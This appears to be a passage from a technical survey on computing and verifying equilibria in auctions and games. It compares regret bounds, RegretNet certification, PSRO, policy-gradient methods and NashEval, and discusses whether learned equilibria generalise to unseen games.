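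With independent values, the bound on regret at any value is the largest average gain found on the grid, plus an allowance for jumps between grid points, plus an allowance for sampling error:

4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ))

Here N is the number of samples, n is the number of bidders, d measures how complicated the payoffs are, and δ controls the confidence level. For two bidders and ten million samples, the sampling allowance is about 0.0095 at 95% confidence, even if d is only 1. The allowance for jumps adds about 0.05. The total, roughly 0.06, is more than the 1/24 (about 0.042) that a bidder with value 1 could gain by changing its bid when both bid two thirds of their values. The bound is therefore safe but very conservative, like the sampling guarantees for payoff tables.

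In a combinatorial first-price auction with l items, the upper bound on d grows in proportion to l × 2ˡ. Going from two items to ten multiplies this bound by 1,280 and the number of samples needed by roughly as much. Pieroth and Sandholm acknowledge this exponential growth and suggest that auctions with more structure, such as those where items are substitutes, might allow tighter bounds.

Pieroth and Sandholm also cover correlated values, but only for ex ante regret. When values are correlated, a bidder's own value tells her something about her rivals, and a sample almost never contains the same value twice. They therefore group similar values together and add an allowance for how much the rivals' distribution changes within each group. Narrower groups reduce this allowance but contain fewer samples. The change within a group is also often hard to calculate. They leave tests on learned strategies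 to future work.

### Auctions with several rounds

A deviation in the first round of a sequential auction can change what everyone does later, so the analyst has to search over complete plans. Pieroth and colleagues divide both the bids and the information players receive into steps. Their program simulates many games and finds the best plan that gives one bid for each step of information.

They prove that with enough simulations and fine enough steps, the estimate is at least as large as the true gain from any deviation whose bids change smoothly. This is a result about the limit, so it doesn't give the error for a particular number of steps. It also assumes that payoffs change smoothly with players' actions, which isn't true when a slightly higher bid can win an item.

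An example from the paper shows why some smoothness is necessary. A leader picks a number, and a follower then gives her a payoff of 1 if she picked exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. If the program tests only multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it will never try √2, however fine the steps become.

Pieroth and colleagues tested the program on a two-round auction in which the opponents played the known equilibrium, so the true regret was zero. The estimate was far too high when they ran few simulations. With many, it fell slightly below zero because even the best stepped plan did a little worse than the smooth equilibrium strategy. For learned strategies in a four-round first-price auction, the average estimate was −0.0016. True regret can't be negative, so the other estimates could also be off by at least that much.

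The program took about two minutes for a two-round game and five hours for a similar four-round game, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. It also checks only for Nash equilibrium, so players might still behave badly in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

### How reliable RegretNet's regret is

RegretNet has the same problem. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that RegretNet's measured regret is only approximate. The gradient search can stop at a false report that is only locally best, which makes the regret estimate too low.

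In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) measured how much this search misses. They replaced the smooth functions in RegretNet with similar ones made of straight pieces. An integer program can then find the exact best false report for any set of true values by working through the possible combinations of pieces.

RegretNet's fractional payments multiply several unknowns together, which makes the program much harder to solve. So Curry and colleagues also trained networks that set payments directly, with a penalty whenever an honest bidder would pay more than her allocation is worth. These networks are often faster to check, but they no longer guarantee that honest bidders never lose money. They also gave some networks extra training to reduce the number of combinations the program must consider.

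The table compares a gradient search of 1,000 steps with the exact search. For auctions with two bidders, it shows the results for the first:

| Auction | Network | Regret from gradient search | Exact regret | Share found | Seconds per exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Fractional payments | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% | 25.6 |
| | Fractional payments, extra training | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% | 7.2 |
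| | Direct payments, extra training | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Fractional payments | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% | 13.9 |
| | Fractional payments, extra training | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% | 5.8 |
| | Direct payments, extra training | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% | 5.5 |

The gradient search missed between a sixth and almost half of the regret. It may miss a different share for the original RegretNet, which had a measured regret below 0.001 and differs from Curry and colleagues' networks. If the search also found only 53% of RegretNet's regret, a measured regret of 0.001 would mean a true regret of about 0.0019. That is still small, but it matters when two designs differ in revenue by only 1% or 2%. The first network in the table earned 0.593 from a single buyer, although no strategyproof auction can earn more than about 0.549.

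The exact search is also limited because each run covers only one set of true values. The average over many sets is still an estimate, and a bidder might gain more at values that nobody checked.

For single-item auctions, one can check every set of bids at once. An auction is strategyproof if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, use an integer program to search a small network for any bids that break the first condition. They train the network further on any such bids the program finds. If that fails, they raise the winner's price to a level above which she always wins.

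Guo and colleagues also built a strategyproof version of RegretNet in this way, keeping only the allocation network and calculating the payments from it. In their main comparison on correlated values, it earned on average 2.7% less than an upper limit on revenue that strategyproof auctions generally can't reach. Their own method, which trains a network to imitate the allocation behind that limit, came within 0.26% of it. The exact check works only for very small networks, and they apply it only to auctions where each bidder wants a single item.

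### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In games such as Go, nobody can test every plan or compute the best reply exactly. The usual alternative is to freeze the trained player and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. Pieroth and Sandholm point out that this gives only a lower bound on regret, but that the bound can be very informative.

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, is much stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against it. Two copies of KataGo that alternate going first should each win about half their games, so switching to the trained opponent's strategy would raise a player's win rate by about 47 percentage points. KataGo's strategy is therefore far from equilibrium.

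The opponents were not especially good at Go. The most effective ones led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, because KataGo didn't detect the threat until too late. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed the weakness, probably because copies of KataGo rarely play this way against each other.

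In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this attack: training on hand-made examples of it, repeatedly training against new opponents, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original. A player that beats every known opponent can therefore still have high regret, so the test has to include opponents trained specifically against the player's latest version.

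### Candidates from a payoff model

With a payoff table, the analyst can calculate the regret from every listed deviation without a search, but has to run the simulator to test any others. She also needs new simulations when a network predicts the deviation payoffs, because a solver tends to pick mixtures for which the network underestimates the gain from deviating.

Bosshard and colleagues' bound applies to a candidate from any source, including one from a table. In the three-rule table for the two-bidder auction, neither bidder has any regret when both bid 0.4v. But on a fine enough grid of values, the bound would show that a bidder can gain up to 1/60 by switching, with the largest gain at a value of 5/6.

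## Simulation cost and direct comparisons

An analyst with a limited number of simulator runs can spread them over many combinations of strategies to fit a payoff model, or learn an equilibrium directly and concentrate them on the strategies that arise during training.

### What the simulations pay for

For the three-rule table in the two-bidder auction, the cautious sampling guarantee required about 170,000 runs per pairing, or about a million for all six. To confirm that it is an equilibrium of the table for both bidders to bid 0.4v, the analyst needs only the three pairings in which the rival bids 0.4v. The other half of the runs estimated payoffs that don't affect this answer, although she can reuse them for other questions.

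At NPGA's standard settings, each training step for one bidder takes about 8.4 million simulated auctions, so 5,000 steps take about 42 billion. The result is a strategy close to v/2, which the table could never produce. But most of those auctions tested strategies the networks no longer use, so they are of little use for anything else. If a third bidder joins, the networks must be retrained, although the old ones may be a good starting point.

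The two results differ in accuracy, and NPGA's standard settings suit auctions that a graphics processor can simulate with very little computation, so these figures don't show that a table is 40,000 times more efficient. NPGA's standard settings are impractical with a slow simulator. In the supply-chain game where one run took seven processor-hours, a single NPGA step at these settings would take about 6,700 processor-years. Smaller batches would reduce this time but make the slope estimates much noisier.

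PSRO simulates games both to fill its payoff table and to train each new strategy. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulation is the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. It proposes a version that chooses opponents from a limited window of strategies instead of the full set.

### Searching for bids with and without a payoff model

Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, tested both approaches on the same auctions. They represent each bidding strategy as a neural network and improve it with natural evolution strategies, which estimate slopes from random changes to the weights, much as NPGA does. Four methods use this search in different ways:

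- **Repeated best response** trains each new strategy against the previous one alone.
- **Fictitious play** trains against an equal mixture of all earlier strategies.
- **Replicator dynamics** fits a payoff model to the strategies found so far, solves it, and trains against the resulting mixture.
- **Minimax** searches for a single strategy with low regret, and runs a separate search for the best deviation every time it needs to measure that regret.

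Only replicator dynamics uses a payoff model. Its network takes the share of opponents using each strategy and predicts what every strategy would earn. To find the deviation payoffs of a mixture, the program enters the mixture's probabilities in place of these shares. This is reasonable with many players, but with five bidders there are only four opponents, so the actual shares can be far from the probabilities.

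The tests used two kinds of auction with no known equilibrium formula. In the scheduling auction, bidders compete for time slots, and each needs a certain number of slots to complete a task. In the other, bidders compete for identical goods, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Every slot or unit has its own second-price auction, and all the auctions take place at once. The table shows estimated regret with five bidders and five items:

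| Method | Scheduling | Identical goods |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 19.1 | 49.7 |
| Fictitious play | 3.47 | 28.9 |
| Replicator dynamics with payoff model | 2.51 | 26.0 |
| Minimax | 3.51 | 7.62 |
| Hand-written strategy from earlier research | 5.30 | 11.0 |

The payoff model reduced regret by 28% in the scheduling auction and 10% in the other, compared with fictitious play. Li and Wellman consider these gaps relatively small and note that the model required much more computation. To train it on M strategies, they estimated M payoffs for each of 2,000 combinations of opponents, with 500 samples per payoff. That makes a million samples per strategy, or 30 million for a set of 30 strategies. If the program does this every time it adds a strategy, reaching 30 strategies takes about 465 million samples that fictitious play doesn't need.

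Minimax did far better than fictitious play for identical goods but slightly worse for scheduling. Li and Wellman suggest that scheduling is harder for a single strategy because winning one slot too few makes all the others worthless. Their graphs compare the methods by number of iterations, which favours minimax. Each minimax iteration runs dozens of searches for a best response, because it measures regret separately for every change to the weights, while each iteration of fictitious play runs only one. The results therefore don't show which method does best for the same number of simulated auctions.

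The regret estimates count only deviations to the about 600 strategies that the four methods had produced. To avoid favoring deviations that did well by chance, Li and Wellman first tested each one on 5,000 samples, then retested the best ten on 50,000. They also tested switching to the hand-written strategy, which was not in that pool. In the scheduling auction, a bidder could gain 3.46 by switching to it from the minimax strategy but nothing by switching from repeated best response, which had by far the highest regret in the table. Testing a single deviation can thus rank methods in almost the opposite order from the regret estimates.

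The poor results for repeated best response are weak evidence about NPGA, although both are forms of self-play, because NPGA adjusts every bidder's strategy in small steps instead of switching to a full best response to the latest strategy.

### Policy gradients against PSRO

The largest comparison covers board and dice games rather than auctions. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran seven algorithms on five two-player games with hidden information. One is phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. In each game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and there are between 6 million and 27 million situations where a player might have to make a decision. They wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds. Exploitability here is the average payoff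 of the most damaging possible opponent, who plays each side half the time. Zero means equilibrium, and 1 means that this opponent wins every game.

Three of the algorithms are general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's probabilities towards actions that earned more. They include proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Pieroth and colleagues used for multi-stage auctions, and magnetic mirror descent, whose update chooses the new policy π to maximise

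E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the policy towards a target ρ, such as playing at random, and the third limits the size of each step. PPO has similar features.

The pull towards a target can stop players from spiralling. In the earlier game with payoff xy, gradient learning multiplied the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01 at each step. Suppose each player also moves towards zero at a rate of α times her current number. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier becomes

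(1 − 0.1α)² + 0.01

At α = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so the players now spiral inwards. The pull does not move this equilibrium because it is also the target. In most games the pull shifts the result slightly, so a larger α makes learning more stable but less accurate.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting. They then ran the best five settings ten more times each. The whole comparison took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. The table shows PSRO's exploitability on four of the games. A tenth of its settings did at least as well as the figures in the first and third columns:

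| Game | Best tenth of settings | Median setting | Best tenth, longer training per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Dark hex, abrupt rules | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt rules | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, where a player who tries an occupied cell loses her turn. PSRO succeeded only in ordinary dark hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player can always win that game without randomising, so one good strategy is enough.

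Training each new PSRO strategy about 20 times longer made the results worse, probably because fewer strategies then fit into the budget. Filling in the payoff table also takes more games as strategies are added. By default, the program played 1,000 games to train each strategy and 1,000 to estimate each table entry. If both players have 20 strategies and each adds one, training takes 2,000 games, but estimating the 41 new entries takes 41,000.

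The result is weaker evidence against payoff models than it looks. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. They also trained its strategies with DQN, an older method that learns the value of each action, so some of the gap may come from DQN rather than the payoff table. All the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, and Rudolph and colleagues explicitly don't claim to have settled the question.

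The study explains why policy gradients looked so weak in earlier comparisons. They did best on average when the weight on random play was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, so researchers who used the defaults were comparing their own methods with badly tuned policy gradients.

Later comparisons don't settle how PSRO ranks against other methods. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a new policy gradient method with at least 15% lower exploitability for about 5% more computation, but the only rivals it names are other policy gradient methods. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) presents an improved PSRO and measures it after 100 rounds with exact best responses, so the results don't account for the computation needed to learn those responses.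 *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the games in the large comparison require little exploration, so the ranking might change where rewards are rare.

### Self-play in a takeover auction

Zain Naboulsi's *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (June 2026) returns the comparison to auctions. It models two companies that bid for a third without knowing its exact value. Each sees a noisy estimate, makes a sealed bid, and pays its bid if it wins.

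The study compares learning methods with solvers that work through the whole game. One of these is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which repeatedly calculates how much better each action would have done in every situation and shifts probability towards the better ones. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. In an auction with five possible values and six possible bids, the results were:

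| Method | Exploitability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.0037 | 69 seconds |
| PSRO with exact best responses | 0.0048 | 44 seconds |
| Phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO | 0.013 | about 300 seconds |
| PPO | 0.016 | about 300 seconds |
| Neural fictitious play | 0.496 | 187 seconds |

PPO and its variant were again the best of the learning methods, but here PSRO beat them in accuracy and speed, probably because it could calculate best responses exactly instead of training networks to find them. PSRO's poor results in the board games may therefore be due more to learning best responses than to the payoff table.

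CFR's advantage in speed shrinks as the game grows, because it has to work through every possible course of play. Naboulsi measured how long each method took to bring exploitability down to 0.05:

| States in the game | CFR | PPO | Lowest exploitability under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,005 | 2 seconds | 193 seconds | 0.006 |
| 15,811 | 32 seconds | 238 seconds | 0.022 |
| 56,905 | 156 seconds | 278 seconds, in two of three runs | 0.044 |
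| 364,765 | 1,550 seconds | not reached | 0.128 |

PPO's time barely rises, but it never overtakes CFR. PPO used the settings chosen for a small game throughout, so better tuning might have helped in the largest game.

In a still larger auction, each bidder receives eight estimates of the target's value. The game can unfold in about 610 trillion ways, so it is impossible to run CFR or calculate exploitability exactly. Naboulsi instead trained an opponent against each strategy. The opponent gained 0.071 against a simple bidder who ignores the winner's curse, and nothing against the PPO strategies. This is encouraging, but the test misses small weaknesses. With three estimates per bidder, where exact figures were available, it became unreliable below about 0.10 and reported 0.028 for a true exploitability of 0.05. With eight estimates, that threshold could be higher.

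The solver comparison also changes the auction itself. To make one bidder's gain the other's loss, Naboulsi scores each bidder by her own profit minus her rival's. In the two-bidder auction with evenly spread values, this would raise the equilibrium bid from v/2 to 2v/3. Suppose the rival bids two thirds of his value. If a bidder with value v raises her bid b slightly, each extra win earns her v − b and also deprives the rival of the b/2 he would have kept. The gain balances the higher price when

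v − b + b/2 = b

which gives b = 2v/3. The seller would earn 0.444 on average instead of 0.333. A solver with zero exploitability in the altered game would therefore still have a regret of 1/72 in the real auction. Naboulsi recognises the problem and uses a separate solver with the bidders' own profits for the economic results.

### How payoff errors reach the equilibrium

Errors in a payoff model can waste a large simulation budget by leading to the wrong equilibrium. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 0.2. In equilibrium, a player chooses each option with probability 1/3. If the analyst overestimates A's margin over B as 0.4, the estimated equilibrium puts 1/4 on A, 1/4 on B and 1/2 on C. Although the error makes A look stronger, the extra probability goes to C, which beats A. An opponent who knows the true margins can gain 0.05 on average by always choosing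 B.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors when payoffs come from past records instead of a simulator. Its method, NashEval, compares AI systems using people's recorded preferences. For each context, such as a prompt, the payoff of system j against system k is the share of people who prefer j minus the share who prefer k. The equilibrium is a mixture of systems that no other mixture beats on average. Combining different people's preferences can produce cycles like those above, so a single ranking may not exist.

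Each person saw only a few systems, so most of the payoffs are missing in any one context. If we fit a model to predict the missing preferences and solve the payoff matrix with those predictions, any systematic error in the model passes directly into the equilibrium. Ma and colleagues call this plug-in bias.

To limit how much payoff errors change the equilibrium, they add a small penalty, of strength κ, for concentrating probability on a few systems. The error in the equilibrium is then at most the error in the payoffs divided by κ. With only two systems and a margin of m, for example, the stronger one gets probability 1/2 + m/(2κ), up to a maximum of 1. At κ = 0.01, which they use in several experiments, changing the margin from 0.01 to −0.01 moves all the probability from one system to the other. A stronger penalty would make the equilibrium less sensitive to payoff errors but move it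 closer to an equal mixture.

NashEval also corrects the payoff estimates themselves. In the simplest case, the corrected value for one record is

μ̂ + (S/ê) × (Z − μ̂)

where μ̂ is the predicted payoff, S is 1 if the person compared the two systems and 0 otherwise, and ê is the estimated probability of that comparison. Z is the person's answer: 1, 0 or −1. Suppose the true payoff is 0.2, the model predicts 0.5, and people make this comparison 10% of the time. If ê is also 0.1, the correction averages −0.3, which gives exactly 0.2. If ê is 0.125, the correction averages −0.24 and the result is 0.26. The remaining error of 0.06 is the product of the prediction error, 0.3, and the relative error in the probability, 0.2. It is therefore small if either estimate is good.

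A second model then learns to map contexts to equilibria. It trains on the corrected payoffs by reducing what the best opponent could gain, much like the equilibrium solver networks described earlier. NashEval thus combines the two approaches by first estimating payoffs and then training strategies directly on them.

Ma and colleagues tested it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts and on five driving programs in 256 configurations. The table shows exploitability:

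| Method | Language models | Driving programs |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval with corrected payoffs | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval with plug-in payoffs | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| One score per system in each context | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One mixture for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The correction reduced exploitability by about 5% for the language models. For the driving programs, the difference was 0.002, well below the standard deviation of 0.007 between runs. Adapting the mixture to the context helped more. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beat every competitor head to head, but in their results the version with one plug-in score per system beat it by 0.014 on the language models.

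Using the learned map is also faster than solving each game separately, and its running time stays steady as the number of systems grows. However, the solver in that comparison tries every subset of systems, so its running time grows exponentially with their number. Standard optimisation methods can solve such two-player games much faster, so the practical advantage is probably smaller.

Plug-in bias matters for simulation-based games when a fitted function μ̂ fills the gaps in a payoff table. Plain simulator averages are noisy but do not have this bias. According to Ma and colleagues, existing methods for simulated games do not correct for it. The correction should be easier in these games because an analyst who chooses profiles at random knows the exact probability of simulating each one. Errors in μ̂ would then cancel on average, although dividing by a small probability would make the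 estimates noisier.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies runs NPGA and a payoff-model method on the same auction with the same number of simulator calls. SODA was faster than NPGA in small auctions, but neither builds a payoff model. Li and Wellman's test comes closest, but the methods they compared used very different amounts of simulation.

*DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) trains bidders for auctions with several rounds. It estimates a payoff table in each situation, solves it, and trains the networks to imitate the solution. A full table for four bidders with 16 possible bids each contains 262,144 payoffs. A pairwise version treats every pair of bidders as a separate two-player game, which needs only 1,536 payoffs, and averages the solutions. With three bidders, those trained with either version spent similar shares of their budgets, and the pairwise version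 trained faster. But an average of two-player equilibria may not be an equilibrium of the full auction, and the study doesn't measure regret, which is how much a bidder could gain by deviating.

A fair test would give every method the same black-box simulator and count every call to it, including calls for tuning, which can greatly increase the total. In the board-game study, each algorithm had a budget of 10 million steps per run, but choosing its settings for one game took 150 runs, or 1.5 billion steps. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) is a useful example on a smaller scale. It compares two ways to choose which payoffs to simulate inside PSRO, plotting the results against the total number of simulator calls. It also measures exploitability in the full game, because the two methods go on to train different strategies.

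Researchers should keep the bidders' own profits as payoffs in the auctions and measure regret with an independent check, such as Bosshard and colleagues' upper bound. They would need to repeat the test with several budgets and with both fast and slow simulators. They should also ask a second question, such as whether another equilibrium exists or what happens when a new bidding rule becomes available, because a test that stops at the first equilibrium doesn't measure the benefit of a payoff model's ability to reuse runs.

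## Whether learned equilibria carry over to games not seen in training

In the two-bidder auction, bidding half one's value is only an equilibrium because of facts that could easily change, such as the number of bidders or the distribution of their values. The table shows how much a bidder loses on average by still bidding v/2 after one such fact has changed:

| What changes | Best rule after the change | Average loss from bidding v/2 |
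|---|---|---|
| Values: high ones become more common, so a value is below v with probability v² | 2v/3 | 0.023, or 11% of her payoff |
| Players: a third bidder joins | 2v/3 | 0.016, or 12.5% |
| Rules: the seller sets a minimum price of 0.5 | v/2 + 1/(8v), for v of at least 0.5 | 0.125, because v/2 never wins |
| Opponent: the rival bids 0.4v | v/2 or 0.4, whichever is smaller | 0.010, or 5% |

In the first three rows, all bidders keep bidding v/2, and the loss is their regret in the new game. In the last row, the game is the same, but the rival no longer plays the equilibrium. An analyst can retrain if she knows that the values, players or rules have changed, but she can't retrain against an opponent whose strategy she doesn't know.

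### Why self-play ties a strategy to one game

An NPGA network for a single item takes only the bidder's value as input. The number of rivals, the distribution of their values and the auction's rules shape the network's weights because they affect the payoffs during training. But if a third bidder joins after training, the network still makes the same bid for each value, because its input hasn't changed.

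Self-play also covers only the opponents that arise during training. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy still earns at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Equilibrium bids in an auction have no such guarantee. If the rival in the two-bidder auction starts bidding his full value, v/2 is still the best reply, but it earns 1/12 on average instead of 1/6.

A network can adapt to a new game only if its input describes that game. Equilibrium solver networks receive the whole payoff table, and NashEval receives a context such as a prompt. Researchers can therefore test how well these methods' results on the training games predict their results on new ones.

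### A guarantee for games from the same source

Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, prove a bound on the difference. They fix the number of players and actions, scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that every game, in training and in testing, is an independent draw from the same distribution D. Let L_S(h) be the average regret of network h on its m training games, and L_D(h) its expected regret on a new game from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class under consideration satisfies

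L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≤ 2Δₘ + 4√(2 ln(4/δ)/m)

where Δₘ is the smallest value, over all r > 0, of

√(2 ln N(r)/m) + 2r

N(r) measures how varied the networks in the class are. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every network has one whose probabilities differ from its own by at most r in total on any game. The bound limits how much regret on new games can exceed regret on the training games. This limit shrinks with more training games and grows with the flexibility of the networks. It is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound and holds for any training method.

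The proof relies on regret changing only gradually with the payoffs, as in the 2ε bound for estimated payoff tables.

The bound is less helpful when calculated for the experiments by Duan and colleagues, who used about 17,800 training games of each kind. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is 0.089, and reducing that to 0.01 would take 1.4 million games. Their two-player games had 300 actions per player, so each game had 180,000 payoffs. With the paper's own estimate of N(r) for games of that size, the other term is far above 1, the largest possible regret.

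The networks did much better than the bound requires. Across nine kinds of game, average regret on new games was always below 0.001, compared with 0.06 to 0.47 for random strategies. But some of these games are poor tests. In the voting game, ties go to the candidate with the lowest number, so everyone voting for candidate 1 is always an equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, each player receives the lowest amount that anyone requests, and everyone requesting the minimum is always an equilibrium. A network could reach zero regret in both games without using the payoffs.

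Even a tight bound of this kind would cover only new games from D, so it would not apply if an analyst trained on random tables and then solved tables from an auction. It also limits only the average regret, and an average of 0.001 is compatible with a regret of 0.1 in one game out of every hundred.

### Larger and differently drawn games

The number of weights in the Neural Equilibrium Solver (NES) doesn't depend on the number of strategies, so Marris and colleagues could take a network trained on 8×8 games and run it on other sizes. The table repeats the measures used earlier for networks trained on each size separately:

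| Table size | Gain from deviating, 8×8 network | Gain under uniform play | Distance from exact solution, 8×8 network | Distance, network trained on this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4.44 | 1.10 | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| 8×8 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 16×16 | 0.000 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| 32×32 | 0.000 | 0.74 | unknown | unknown |
| 64×64 | 0.000 | 0.59 | unknown | unknown |

In games larger than those it was trained on, the network gave recommendations that no player could gain by deviating from. But in 16×16 games, its recommendations were about 30 times as far from the intended equilibrium as those of a network trained on games of that size. One possible explanation is that the network outputs a penalty for every deviation, and a larger game has more deviations, so penalties of the usual size add up to too much. They would rule out every profitable deviation but push the recommendations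 further from uniform than necessary.

The figure of 4.44 for 4×4 games is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.150 in the same row, because at this payoff scale, moving 15% of the probability away from an exact equilibrium can create a total gain of at most 2.4. One of the two numbers is probably wrong, but either way the network did much worse on small games than one trained for them. Marris and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of sizes, which Thoma and colleagues later did for their networks that design incentives.

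Networks can also be tested on games that are the same size as those in training but come from a different distribution. In *Deep Learning to Play Games*, the earlier version of their paper, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained networks on a quarter of all 2×2 games and tested them on the rest. In one of two versions of the experiment, the training games were those in which a certain half of each player's payoffs added up to more than the other half. The larger of the two players' regrets averaged 0.09 on the remaining games, compared with 0.003 after training on all games and 0.66 for random play.

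In the other version, Condorelli and Furlan compared two pairs of halves and trained the network on the games where both comparisons came out the same way. The network therefore saw both outcomes of each comparison, but not every combination of outcomes. Regret on the remaining games averaged just 0.01. They describe the results the other way round in their text, but their figures fit the set-up better, because a network has more trouble when a whole side of a comparison is missing. Both versions used the same amount of training data, so the difference in results came from its variety.

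They also checked whether networks trained on games of different sizes produce similar strategies. If each player in a 3×3 game has one action that is always worse than another, removing both bad actions leaves a 2×2 game with the same equilibria. The 3×3 network's probabilities differed from the 2×2 network's by 0.032 on average, but in 1% of the games they differed by at least 0.81, so the two networks produced almost opposite strategies.

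There is less evidence on learned auction rules. RegretNet and GemNet were tested for revenue and regret on new values drawn from the training distribution, with the same number of bidders and items. If the distribution changed, GemNet could lose revenue but would remain strategyproof for any values its menus cover. RegretNet's training limits only average regret, so bidders can still profit by lying when they have values that were rare in training, and a new distribution could make those values common.

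An auction's revenue can fall to zero when bidders' values change, even if bidders never gain by lying. Myerson's auction for two bidders with values between 0 and 1 sets a minimum price of 0.5. If their values instead lie between 0 and 0.5, it never sells the item, while a plain second-price auction would earn 1/6 on average.

### Pursuit on unseen maps

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed both the game and the opponent in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*. In their games, a team of pursuers chases one evader around a map of points joined by roads. All players see each other's positions and move at the same time. A team of two succeeds when one pursuer reaches a point next to the evader.

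Some earlier methods trained pursuers against an evader who always took the shortest path to an exit. Pursuers can learn tactics that exploit this habit but fail against a better evader. Lu and colleagues instead calculated an equilibrium for every training map and used the equilibrium evader as the opponent. They also rewarded the network for imitating the equilibrium pursuers. Without this reward, the network learned slowly, because pursuers rarely catch an equilibrium evader by chance.

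Performance on new maps also depended on how the map was described to the network. The network receives the shortest distance from every point to every player, which means the same thing on any map. It did much worse when Lu and colleagues used coordinates instead.

They trained on 76 computer-generated maps and tested two pursuers on ten others, most of them based on real streets, without further training. Each test consisted of 500 games. Equilibrium pursuers would have caught the evader every time. The table shows the success rates on six of the maps:

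| Map | Trained pursuers, equilibrium evader | Pursuers who take the shortest path, equilibrium evader | Trained pursuers, evader trained against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Times Square | 98% | 14% | 95% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 81% | 98% |
| Sydney Opera House | 74% | 13% | 80% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 2% | 67% |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 60% | 13% | 56% |

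Averaged over all ten maps, the trained pursuers caught the evader in 85% of games and the shortest-path pursuers in 27%. This is good evidence that a learned strategy can carry over to new games. But on some maps the strategy was still far from equilibrium, since the trained pursuers let the evader escape in up to 40% of games they could always have won.

Tests against a weaker opponent would have hidden this weakness. Lu and colleagues trained an evader with the same method as the pursuers, and the pursuers caught it in every game on every map, including the Bund. Evaders trained specifically against the pursuers exposed the weakness on most maps, but usually no better than the equilibrium evader did.

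In a version with five pursuers and eight exits, the new method did at least as well on two unseen maps as earlier methods that had trained on those maps and then spent ten minutes adapting. Lu and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead of exact equilibria for that version.

Applying the approach to auctions would be difficult because it needs a good approximate equilibrium for every training game. Lu and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate one for pursuit games, although the computation time still grows exponentially with the number of pursuers. Their pursuit games are also zero-sum, so a player can play her strategy from any equilibrium without knowing which one her opponent has learned.

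### Equilibria that jump

In other games, players have to agree on an equilibrium, and the one they should agree on can change abruptly. Suppose two firms each choose between a new technology, A, and an old one, B. Choosing B yields a payoff of 0. Choosing A yields x + 1 if the other firm also chooses A, and x − 1 if it doesn't, where x is the quality of the new technology.

B is better whatever the other firm does if x is below −1, and A is better whatever the other firm does if x is above 1. Between −1 and 1, both firms choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. A firm that has learned to play A can therefore meet one that has learned to play B. At x = 0, the firm that plays A then earns −1 instead of the 1 it expected.

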